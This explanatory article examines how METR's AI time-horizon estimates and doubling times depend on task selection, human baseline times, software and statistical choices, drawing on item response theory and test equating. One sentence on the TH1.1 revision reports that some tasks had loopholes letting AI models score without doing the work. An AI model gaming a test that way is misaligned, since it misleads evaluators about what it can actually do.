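# How task choice, human baselines and success thresholds affect estimates of AI progress

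## How does a set of test tasks become a doubling time?

A time horizon measures what an AI model can do in terms of human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. When the time horizons of leading AI models are plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, they fall close to a straight line, which means that they have grown exponentially. The doubling time is how long they take to double. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the original study, gave it as around seven months. Estimates for more recent years are shorter.

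*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recounts that the *New York Times* has compared the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Unlike a transistor count, a horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, how long it judged they would take people, and what success rate it required. The doubling time depends on all of these choices and also on which AI models and years are included in the trend line. Some of these choices change the horizons a lot but barely affect the doubling time.

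AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they count successes. David Rein, a co-author of the study, described the weakness of this method in an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. AI models start near zero on a new benchmark and reach the top score within a few years, and then researchers build a harder one. Scores on the simple language puzzles of 2017 and the software projects of 2025 have no common scale. The time humans take provides a rough one, because people can do both kinds of task and researchers can time them.

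### The tasks and their human times

The main source is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the March study. It uses 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These take humans between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each.

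These two sets are too hard to be useful for older AI models. GPT-3, released in 2020, scored zero on both. So the team wrote 66 very short tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which take people between one and 30 seconds. Without them, the trend line could not have started before 2023, and the team had found that such a short series gave unstable results.

One of the shortest tasks, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rule. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, ideally thirtyfold, by writing custom code for a graphics chip. A program scores every task.

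To find out how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, with bonuses for success and speed. Each timed attempt is called a baseline. A task's human time is the geometric mean of its successful baselines, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Rein prefers the geometric mean because some people take many times longer than others, and one slow attempt should not dominate the figure.

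The study drew on more than 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours. Nearly all attempts at SWAA tasks succeeded, but only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks did. The study excluded failed attempts when calculating human times. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves. For RE-Bench tasks, they set the time at eight hours, because people attempting them had eight hours and were told to score as high as they could.

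Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised a concern about measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. People who can solve a simple differential equation take a couple of minutes, about as long as people who can multiply two-digit numbers take to do that. By this measure the two tasks are equally hard, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein called this an open area but said the choice was partly deliberate. AI models were already answering doctoral-level science questions while failing at errands, and METR wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of steps a task requires, so a long time horizon is not the same thing as a high exam score.

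### From passes and failures to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues then gave the tasks to 12 leading AI models, from GPT-2 (2019) to OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). On the longer tasks, each model worked inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands on a computer and shows it the results. Each model attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six attempts). Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set a passing threshold meant to represent human performance. GPT-2 could not work in the scaffold, so they scored it zero on all tasks except the SWAA ones.

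For each AI model this gives a long table of passes and failures beside human times, with mostly passes at the short end and mostly failures at the long end. The next step is to draw a smooth curve through them, the success curve, whose formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \cdot \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

Here *p* is the AI model's chance of success on a task, *t* the time the task takes a human, *h* the model's horizon and *β* the slope. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A 75% chance is odds of three to one, and a 50% chance has log-odds of zero. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right side is zero, so *p* is 50%, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope is how much the log-odds fall each time *t* doubles.

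If a model's 50% horizon is 60 minutes and the slope is 0.6, a 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon. The model's log-odds of success on that task are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is a 77% chance.

| Human time | Doublings below the horizon | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −1 | −0.6 | 35% |
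| 4 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. This AI model would fail nearly a quarter of 15-minute tasks and still complete nearly a quarter of four-hour tasks. With a slope of 1.2, its horizon would be the same, but it would complete 92% of the 15-minute tasks and 8% of the four-hour ones. Because the horizon alone does not show how reliable an AI model is on shorter tasks, METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is about 12 minutes in this example.

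Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the *h* and *β* that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Many tasks come in families, such as crosswords of several sizes, and an AI model that can do one can often do the rest. Kwa and colleagues therefore gave each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so nine crosswords count as much as three unrelated tasks.

The resulting number refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI model can keep working, and AI models usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% is a success rate across tasks of similar length, so a model's chances on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed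 every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty that the curve describes is therefore about which task the model is given.

### The same fit as a school test

Long before AI researchers faced a similar problem, examiners had to compare the mathematical ability of pupils who had sat different exam papers. Item response theory (IRT) is the set of statistical models built for this. The models estimate both each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty, using only the record of who got which question right.

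The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model. In it the log-odds of a right answer are ability minus difficulty. A pupil whose ability is one unit above the difficulty of a question has a 73% chance, and one whose ability equals it has 50%. The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination as well, which multiplies the difference:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_{\text{item}} \cdot (\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}_{\text{item}})$$

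Discrimination is how sharply a question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. Suppose one pupil's ability is half a unit above a question's difficulty and another's is half a unit below. If the discrimination is 2, their chances of answering correctly are 73% and 27%. If it is 0.5, their chances are 56% and 44%, so the examiner learns very little from the question about who is better.

METR's formula has the same form as the IRT formula, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. IRT estimates difficulty from the test-takers' answers, but METR sets it in advance from human completion times, so AI results can't change it. METR also gives each AI model its own slope, whereas the two-parameter IRT model gives one to each question.

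The advantage of a time horizon is that it has a unit, minutes. IRT abilities have no unit, and adding five to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Kwa and colleagues also note that they can conveniently fit each AI model separately. In IRT, adding a test-taker slightly changes the estimated difficulties, which changes everyone else's score.

The drawback is that two tasks with the same human time count as equally hard for AI, regardless of how AI models performed on them, and often they are not equally hard. Kwa and colleagues compared each AI model's success on each task with what the curve predicted, and found that different models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the test-taker to guess a hidden function, with a penalty for every probe.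 IRT would rate such tasks as more difficult and give extra credit for solving them.

So human time is a stand-in for difficulty, and its quality should be checked. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's method as an application of IRT that uses human time as a covariate, meaning an outside measurement that helps with prediction. They also tested a variant, first tried at METR, in which all AI models share one slope, as in a Rasch model. It predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures, which is a decent reason to doubt that each AI model needs its own slope.

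### The line through the horizons

Release dates have played no part so far. Nguyen and Fithian stress the point, and it matters, because it means that nothing in the success curves forces the horizons to grow exponentially or to grow at all. The dates come in only at the last step, where Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of horizon against release date:

$$\log_2 h = a + b \cdot \text{date}$$

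If *b* is the number of doublings per day, the doubling time is 1/*b* days.

The two ends of the series allow a rough check by hand. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. That is 11.7 doublings in the 74 months between their releases, or about 6.3 months per doubling. The line fitted to all 12 AI models gives a doubling time of 207 days, or 6.8 months. Using only data from 2023 on and leaving out the SWAA tasks gave 172 days, a difference that METR considered within the margin of error. METR has since revised its task suite. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported 196 days for the whole period on both the original suite, TH1, and its successor, TH1.1, though it had to carry over the old values for the earliest AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities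 are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Kwa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for the 207-day doubling time. They calculated it by bootstrapping, which simulates repeating the study by resampling the existing data. In each round, the computer draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family the same way, then runs within each task. It then refits every success curve and fits a new line through the resulting horizons, which gives one doubling time. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the doubling times from 10,000 rounds.

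The same procedure gives intervals for the horizons of single models, and these are very wide. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, published by METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The trend is much more certain than the individual points on it. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. When a sampling round happens to draw easy ones, the horizons of all the AI models go up together, so the trend line rises but its slope changes little.

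The interval reflects only chance variation in which of the collected tasks are drawn in each round. It cannot account for kinds of tasks that METR never collected. The calculation also treats the human times as exact, as ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Kwa and colleagues added random noise to these times in a separate check and found little effect on the trend, but a systematic error can have a larger effect or none at all, depending on its form.

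### Which errors reach the doubling time

A mistake that multiplies every horizon by the same factor *c* adds log₂ *c* to every point on the logarithmic scale. This level shift moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with release date can change the doubling time.

The table shows five imaginary AI models, released seven months apart, each with twice the true horizon of the one before. The third column doubles every horizon. In the last two columns, the first horizon is correct and the error grows steadily, until the newest model's horizon is twice its true value in one column and half in the other.

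| Months since first release | True horizon (minutes) | All doubled | Error growing to 2× | Error growing to ½× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 30 | 60 | 36 | 25 |
| 14 | 60 | 120 | 85 | 42 |
| 21 | 120 | 240 | 202 | 71 |
| 28 | 240 | 480 | 480 | 120 |
| **Doubling time (months)** | **7** | **7** | **5.6** | **9.3** |

The newest AI model has a horizon of 480 minutes in both the third and fourth columns, but the doubling time is right in one column and a fifth too short in the other. Nobody could tell which is which from that model alone. In general, the growth rates of the true horizon and the error add together. If the error doubles every *E* months, then 1/(measured doubling time) = 1/(true doubling time) + 1/*E*.

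Forecasts are much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimate when AI will reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. That requires eight doublings, which at 218 days each would take 4.8 years from o1's release. If o1's horizon were really half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were really twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

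The success curve depends only on the ratio of horizon to human time. If METR's baseliners were all 30% slower than the professionals they stand for, every human time would be 30% too long, and so would every horizon, but the doubling time would not change. If the percentage error differed between short and long tasks, it would distort the doubling time, because short tasks determine the horizons of old AI models and long tasks determine those of new ones.

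Kwa and colleagues found a shorter doubling time when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the code. The analysis counted tasks marked as under 15 minutes as taking 3.9 minutes, but when METR timed people on four of them, the geometric mean was 32.9 minutes. For tasks marked as one to four hours, the estimate of 120 minutes was close to the measured 132. Underestimating the easy tasks gave weaker AI models horizons that were far too low, because those models solve mostly easy tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. The doubling time was around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks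 for AI models of 2024. Four timed tasks are too few to say how much of that gap comes from the annotators' estimates, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways, but underestimating easy tasks would shorten the doubling time.

Errors in task lengths distort METR's doubling time less over the full series than over a single year. Kwa notes that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks were overstated twofold relative to the shortest, with the error growing evenly in between, the measured span would be 14.3 doublings and the doubling time only 7% too short. But if horizons double three times in a year, a twofold error confined to the longest tasks would make three doublings look like four, and that year's doubling time would be a quarter too short. Kwa relays this concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who worries that METR could be misjudging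 how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no baselines.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 tested the distinction on METR's data. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical spread between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The reanalysis could not check whether stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, which would require more data from METR. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, because stronger people finish sooner, and the horizons of the newest AI models would be underestimated. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the measured one.

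## How much does the doubling time change when the tasks change?

Changing the tasks has shifted the doubling time by about a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations in the human times did. In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1, and tested many of the same AI models again. Because the models and their release dates were the same, any difference in the trend must come mainly from the tasks, the software that ran them, or chance.

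METR's announcement of the change, *Time Horizon 1.1*, reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that were not in the original study but later passed its quality checks. It removed 15 tasks and revised 53, of which 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let an AI model score without doing the work. The other 102 original tasks are unchanged and make up less than half of the new suite. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 have a human time from a timed attempt, and METR estimated the rest.

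| AI models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 196 days (oldest models keep their TH1 values) | none |
| From 2023 on | 165 days (interval 129 to 211) | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | −21% |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |

Horizons grow 4.6-fold in a year if they double every 165 days, and 6.9-fold if they double every 131 days. Over three years, they grow by a factor of about 100 at the slower rate and about 330 at the faster one.

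*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the update, calls the faster estimates the update's most relevant news for people who follow AI. But only the estimate changed, since the two figures describe largely the same AI models over the same years, and those models did not improve between the two measurements. The sets of models differ because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had tested on TH1, leaving out some that were no longer available, some that would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some that had been far from the frontier when released.

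The change in doubling time is more surprising than it looks from the old interval, which includes the new figure of 131 days just above its lower end. METR points out that this interval shows how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend. It had no rigid rule for which tasks to include.

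### Old models fell and new ones rose

METR published both estimates for seven AI models. The last column shows the change on the logarithmic scale METR uses to fit the trend line.

| AI model | Release | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.24 |
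| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.10 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.15 |

Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 lowered the horizon estimates for both versions of GPT-4 and raised them for every model from 2025, which makes the trend line steeper. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in the comparison, came out 986 days after the oldest, the first GPT-4. On TH1, its horizon is 54 times as long as GPT-4's, which is 5.7 doublings, or one every 172 days. On TH1.1, it is 91 times as long, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days.

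About four fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4, so progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 looks faster on TH1.1 mostly because the starting point is lower. OpenAI was about to withdraw the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so METR ran it on the new tasks with METR's old software. The change of software therefore cannot explain GPT-4's lower result.

Estimating the doubling time from two models is a crude substitute for fitting a line, because the result depends on which two are chosen. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, 640 days later, the doubling time is 159 days on TH1 and 109 days on TH1.1, a drop of 31%. The earliest and latest models give a drop of only 12%. The fitted line uses all the models, so its doubling time can fall by 21%.

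The TH1 and TH1.1 trend lines since 2019 use the same old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. These three models are much earlier than the others, so they strongly affect the slope. Between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 13.1 times on TH1 and 13.2 times on TH1.1, so the new tasks hardly changed the long-run rate between those two models. They did lower the estimates for the GPT-4 models, in the middle of the series. METR notes that the new points follow a straight line slightly less closely.

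Reusing the old values is a reasonable shortcut for GPT-2, because its horizon depends on the very short SWAA tasks and both suites have 66 of them. It is less safe for GPT-3.5, which is closer to the range where the new tasks made a difference. The unchanged doubling time of 196 days therefore partly reflects the values METR reused, and should not count as independent confirmation of the earlier estimate.

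### Putting two exams on one scale

Examination boards face this problem every year because they cannot reuse a paper that pupils have already seen, and no two papers are equally hard. A mark of 60 this year may be equivalent to 65 on last year's paper. The methods for converting marks between papers are called test equating.

In a common-person design, the same pupils sit both papers, so if they average 60 marks on one and 50 on the other, the second paper is harder. In a common-item design, different pupils sit each paper, but the papers share some questions, called anchor items. If this year's pupils get 70% of the anchor items right and last year's got 60%, this year's group is stronger, and examiners can allow for that before comparing how hard the remaining questions were. The anchor items have to represent the whole paper, so twenty algebra questions would be a poor anchor for a paper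 that is half geometry.

The simplest conversion that allows for both the average and the spread of the marks is linear linking:

$$y = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,(x - \mu_X)$$

Here *x* is a mark on paper X, *y* is the equivalent mark on paper Y, and *μ* and *σ* are each paper's mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the marks spread). The formula matches marks that are the same number of standard deviations above or below the mean. For example, if paper X has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and paper Y has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8, then 70 on paper X is one standard deviation above the mean and converts to 58 on paper Y.

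In a common-person design, examiners calculate the means and standard deviations directly from the pupils' marks. With anchor items and an IRT model, they can estimate the difficulties of the shared questions separately for each group, using that group's answers, and then apply the same formula to those difficulties.

The formula has the form *y* = *Ax* + *B*, where *x* is the logarithm of an AI model's time horizon on TH1 and *y* is the logarithm of its horizon on TH1.1. *B* moves every model up or down by the same amount on the logarithmic scale, a level shift that leaves the doubling time unchanged. *A* stretches or compresses the scale, so the doubling time on TH1.1 is the doubling time on TH1 divided by *A*.

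Seven AI models have horizon estimates from both task suites, which makes this a common-person design. Their geometric mean horizon barely changes, from 50 minutes to 49, but the spread of the logarithms of their horizons grows by a factor of 1.27. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.27 gives 130 days, almost exactly the 131 that METR got by refitting the trend. The new suite shortened horizons below about one hour and lengthened those above it.

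Seven models are a small sample for this estimate, and the two GPT-4 versions account for most of the stretch. Without them, *A* is only 1.06, which would reduce a doubling time of 165 days to 156. The GPT-4 results probably aren't due to chance, because the time horizon of GPT-4o, from May 2024, also dropped, from 9.2 minutes on the old tasks to 6 on the new ones with the same software. The new suite seems harder for weaker models in particular.

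Psychometricians reserve the word "equating" for tests that measure the same thing equally well, so that a pupil has no reason to prefer one to the other. They call any looser connection "linking". By that standard, METR has linked its task suites but has not equated them. It considers TH1.1 the better suite and accepts that it measures something slightly different.

### Human time as the link

METR connects its task suites using the time humans take to complete tasks, rather than anchor items or shared test-takers. This lets it add or remove tasks and still report results in minutes. An exam board could change its questions in the same way if it knew the exact difficulty of each one in advance.

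This works only if human time relates to AI difficulty in the same way in both suites. Suppose METR adds a batch of ten-minute tasks that AI models fail as often as they fail 20-minute tasks in the old suite. An AI model with a horizon of ten minutes and a slope of 0.6 would pass half of the old ten-minute tasks but only 35% of the new ones. Its horizon would fall even though the model had not changed. If the new tasks were harder for AI models than old tasks of the same length, and by the same factor at every length, all horizons would fall by the same proportion and the doubling time would not change. If only the shorter new tasks were harder, only the weaker models' horizons would fall, and the doubling time would get shorter.

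The second pattern is close to what happened to GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This does not prove that the added short tasks caused the change, because METR also revised or removed 68 old tasks, and closing a loophole in a task can lower scores too. Nguyen and Fithian offer a possible reason why these models' horizons changed so much. They find that TH1.1 tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. The horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-4o all lie in that range, where a small difference in success rate can correspond to a large difference in horizon.

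Someone could fit each AI model's success curve to the 102 unchanged tasks alone, once with the old results and once with the new. If the horizons from the two fits agreed, the change in the trend would have to come from the tasks that differ. Otherwise, the software or chance would be responsible. METR ran a similar test.

### The same tasks on different software

Along with the tasks, METR changed the software that runs them. It moved from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The new software could also affect the results, so METR ran five AI models on the old TH1 tasks with both programs to separate the two changes.

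| AI model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Some of these changes are as large as those METR found when it changed the suite, but they go in both directions. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts suited them. For the other three models, METR found no statistically significant difference in scores, even though Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third. Scores were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant for only three tasks. METR examined the outliers and found no pattern.

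The two programs gave similar horizons on the new tasks. GPT-4o's was 6 minutes with Vivaria and 5 with Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. METR concludes that most of the change in horizons comes from the tasks and from random variation between runs, and a relatively small share from the software.

METR's view that the change of tasks mattered more than the change of software is fair for the horizons, but the software also affects the doubling time. GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 were released 560 days apart. On the old tasks, their horizons give a doubling time of 113 days with Vivaria and 102 with Inspect, so changing the software alone can shorten a two-point estimate by 9%. GPT-4o's lower horizon with Inspect would have shortened it by 11%, but a small fall in Opus 4.5's horizon offset part of that. The effect is smaller with the new tasks. The comparison supports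 METR's view, and it also gives an idea of how much a doubling time can vary when the tasks stay the same.

### How few tasks hold up the newest horizons

The choice of tasks also limits how precisely anyone can measure a single AI model's horizon. In a March 2026 analysis, METR ranked the task distribution as the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, ahead of every choice of statistical model. The resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction.

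TH1.1 has 66 tasks that take humans seconds and 162 that take them from about a minute to 30 hours. The longer range covers almost 11 doublings of human time, with about 15 tasks per doubling. If an AI model passes half of 15 unrelated tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 13 percentage points. In practice the error is larger, because the 228 tasks belong to only about 80 families and also differ in topic and in how tidy they are. If the tasks of one length happen to be mostly cybersecurity, a model's success rate at that length depends more on its skill in cybersecurity than on how long the tasks are.

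Adding tasks makes the estimates more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1, but 2.3 times on TH1.1, which has more tasks. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 narrowed from 82 days wide to 54.

The gain did not last long, because AI models were running out of tasks they could not do, a problem testers call saturation. When every pupil gets nearly full marks, an exam can no longer show who is best. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take people longer than eight hours. (METR's count of 31 also includes tasks of exactly eight hours.) Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time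 and four of them reliably.

The interval is lopsided because the tasks constrain its lower end better than its upper end. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the AI model mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. Some bootstrap samples happen to include few long tasks that Opus 4.6 fails, and the success curve fitted to them crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours is extrapolated from the shape of the curve. At the lower end, there are plenty of tasks to keep the estimate from falling too far.

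The first GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came about 1,060 days later. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time between the two is about 138 days. The lower end of the interval for its horizon gives 163 days, and the upper end gives 104. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, since a lucky draw of easy tasks would raise GPT-4's horizon as well, and a fitted line uses more than two models. But the last point in a series strongly affects the slope, and here it is also the least certain.

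A handful of tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon substantially. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks as a check, most AI models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the model had done very well.

Mistakes in the analysis also have larger effects near the edge of the suite. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program penalized steep slopes too strongly. This tended to raise the horizons of strong AI models and lower those of weak ones, which makes a doubling time too short. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed early ones less. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 from 151 days to about 159. The January figures for TH1 and TH1.1 both date from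 before the correction, so the error probably affects the comparison between them less than it affects either figure alone.

By May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, it had also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

### Longer tasks and the 3.6-month figure

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but these are hard to make and may differ in kind from short ones. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people could not usefully share the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the one before. But a month-long software project may be a bundle of shorter jobs, in the way that a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred half-minute tasks. METR tries to exclude such bundles, and would count a thousand one-hour maths problems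 as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but it is harder to tell whether a real project is a bundle.

If Cotra is right, human time could stop being useful as a link at the task lengths where METR now needs it. An AI model that can do two-week jobs, plan and keep records might manage month-long jobs without being much more capable, and its horizon would then rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has instead proposed measuring how long a large team would need, which would count a project that divides easily as shorter.

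METR released its next suite, TH2, in November 2026 with the report by Kinniment and colleagues. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that it adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as some that require judgement and that no program can score. Most of the human completion times are estimates. Citing the news site *The Information*, Faisal writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

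That is about 110 days. How this compares with TH1.1 depends on the starting year of the trend, which Faisal does not give. A doubling time of 110 days is 16% shorter than the 131 days METR found for models from 2023 on, but 24% longer than the 89 days for models from 2024 on, so progress on the new suite could be faster or slower than on the old one. It is clearly shorter than the 196 days of the full series, but so are both of the recent TH1.1 doubling times.

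Comparing a new horizon with an old one doesn't give a reliable rate either. A working week is about 40 hours. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the lower end of its interval, then reaching 40 hours took almost three doublings. If it was 66 hours, there was no growth. Saturation weakens the link between suites as well as the last results on the old one, because the old suite measured the strongest AI models worst, and those are the models both suites should have in common. Models of middling strength would link the suites better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 all have horizons well inside the range of TH1.1, and their results on both suites would show whether TH2 stretches the scale again.

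## Do other kinds of work show the same trend?

TH1, TH1.1 and TH2 consist mainly of software and AI research tasks, so their doubling times might hold only for that kind of work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* looked for the trend in nine benchmarks, on subjects from doctoral-level science to web browsing. METR found exponential or slightly faster growth wherever it could estimate a horizon, but horizons in some domains were up to 100 times shorter than in others. It gave no horizon for questions about videos, because AI models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones.

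Growth can therefore be similar in two domains even when one is years behind the other. But METR could show this only for domains where longer tasks are clearly harder for AI, because it left the others out of the comparison.

### A horizon from a single score

METR mostly used published scores instead of running new tests. This made it hard to estimate success curves, which have two unknowns, the horizon and the slope. Most benchmarks publish only one overall percentage for each AI model, and many combinations of horizon and slope fit the same percentage.

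Where METR had results for single tasks, or for groups of easier and harder ones, it estimated both unknowns. Otherwise it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score, given how long the benchmark's tasks take people. It also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions:

$$p = c + (1-c)\cdot\sigma\left(\beta \cdot \log_2\frac{h}{t}\right)$$

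Here *σ* turns log-odds into a probability and *c* is the chance of guessing right. With four options, *c* is 25%, so an AI model succeeds 62.5% of the time on a task as long as its horizon. Psychometricians call this the three-parameter model.

The estimate of progress depends heavily on the assumed slope. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people an hour, and one AI model scores 50% while another, released a year later, scores 77%.

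| True slope | Horizon of the first model | Horizon of the second model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 hour | 16 hours | 3 months |
| 0.6 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 12 months |

A wrong slope therefore changes the estimated growth rate, rather than just shifting every horizon by the same factor. If the true slope is twice the assumed one, the estimated doubling time is half what it should be. METR also tried the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems for which it had detailed results. The shortcut made growth look too fast there, because the true slope is much steeper than the assumed 0.6. On METR's own software tasks, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. This is weaker evidence for the shortcut than it seems, because 0.6 is the average slope on those same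 tasks.

METR also excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the AI models had a slope below 0.25 on it, because it then considered human time too poor a guide to difficulty. At a slope of 0.25, an AI model that completes half of all one-hour tasks still completes 38% of four-hour tasks. METR could apply this rule only to benchmarks with detailed results, because it had assumed the slope for the others.

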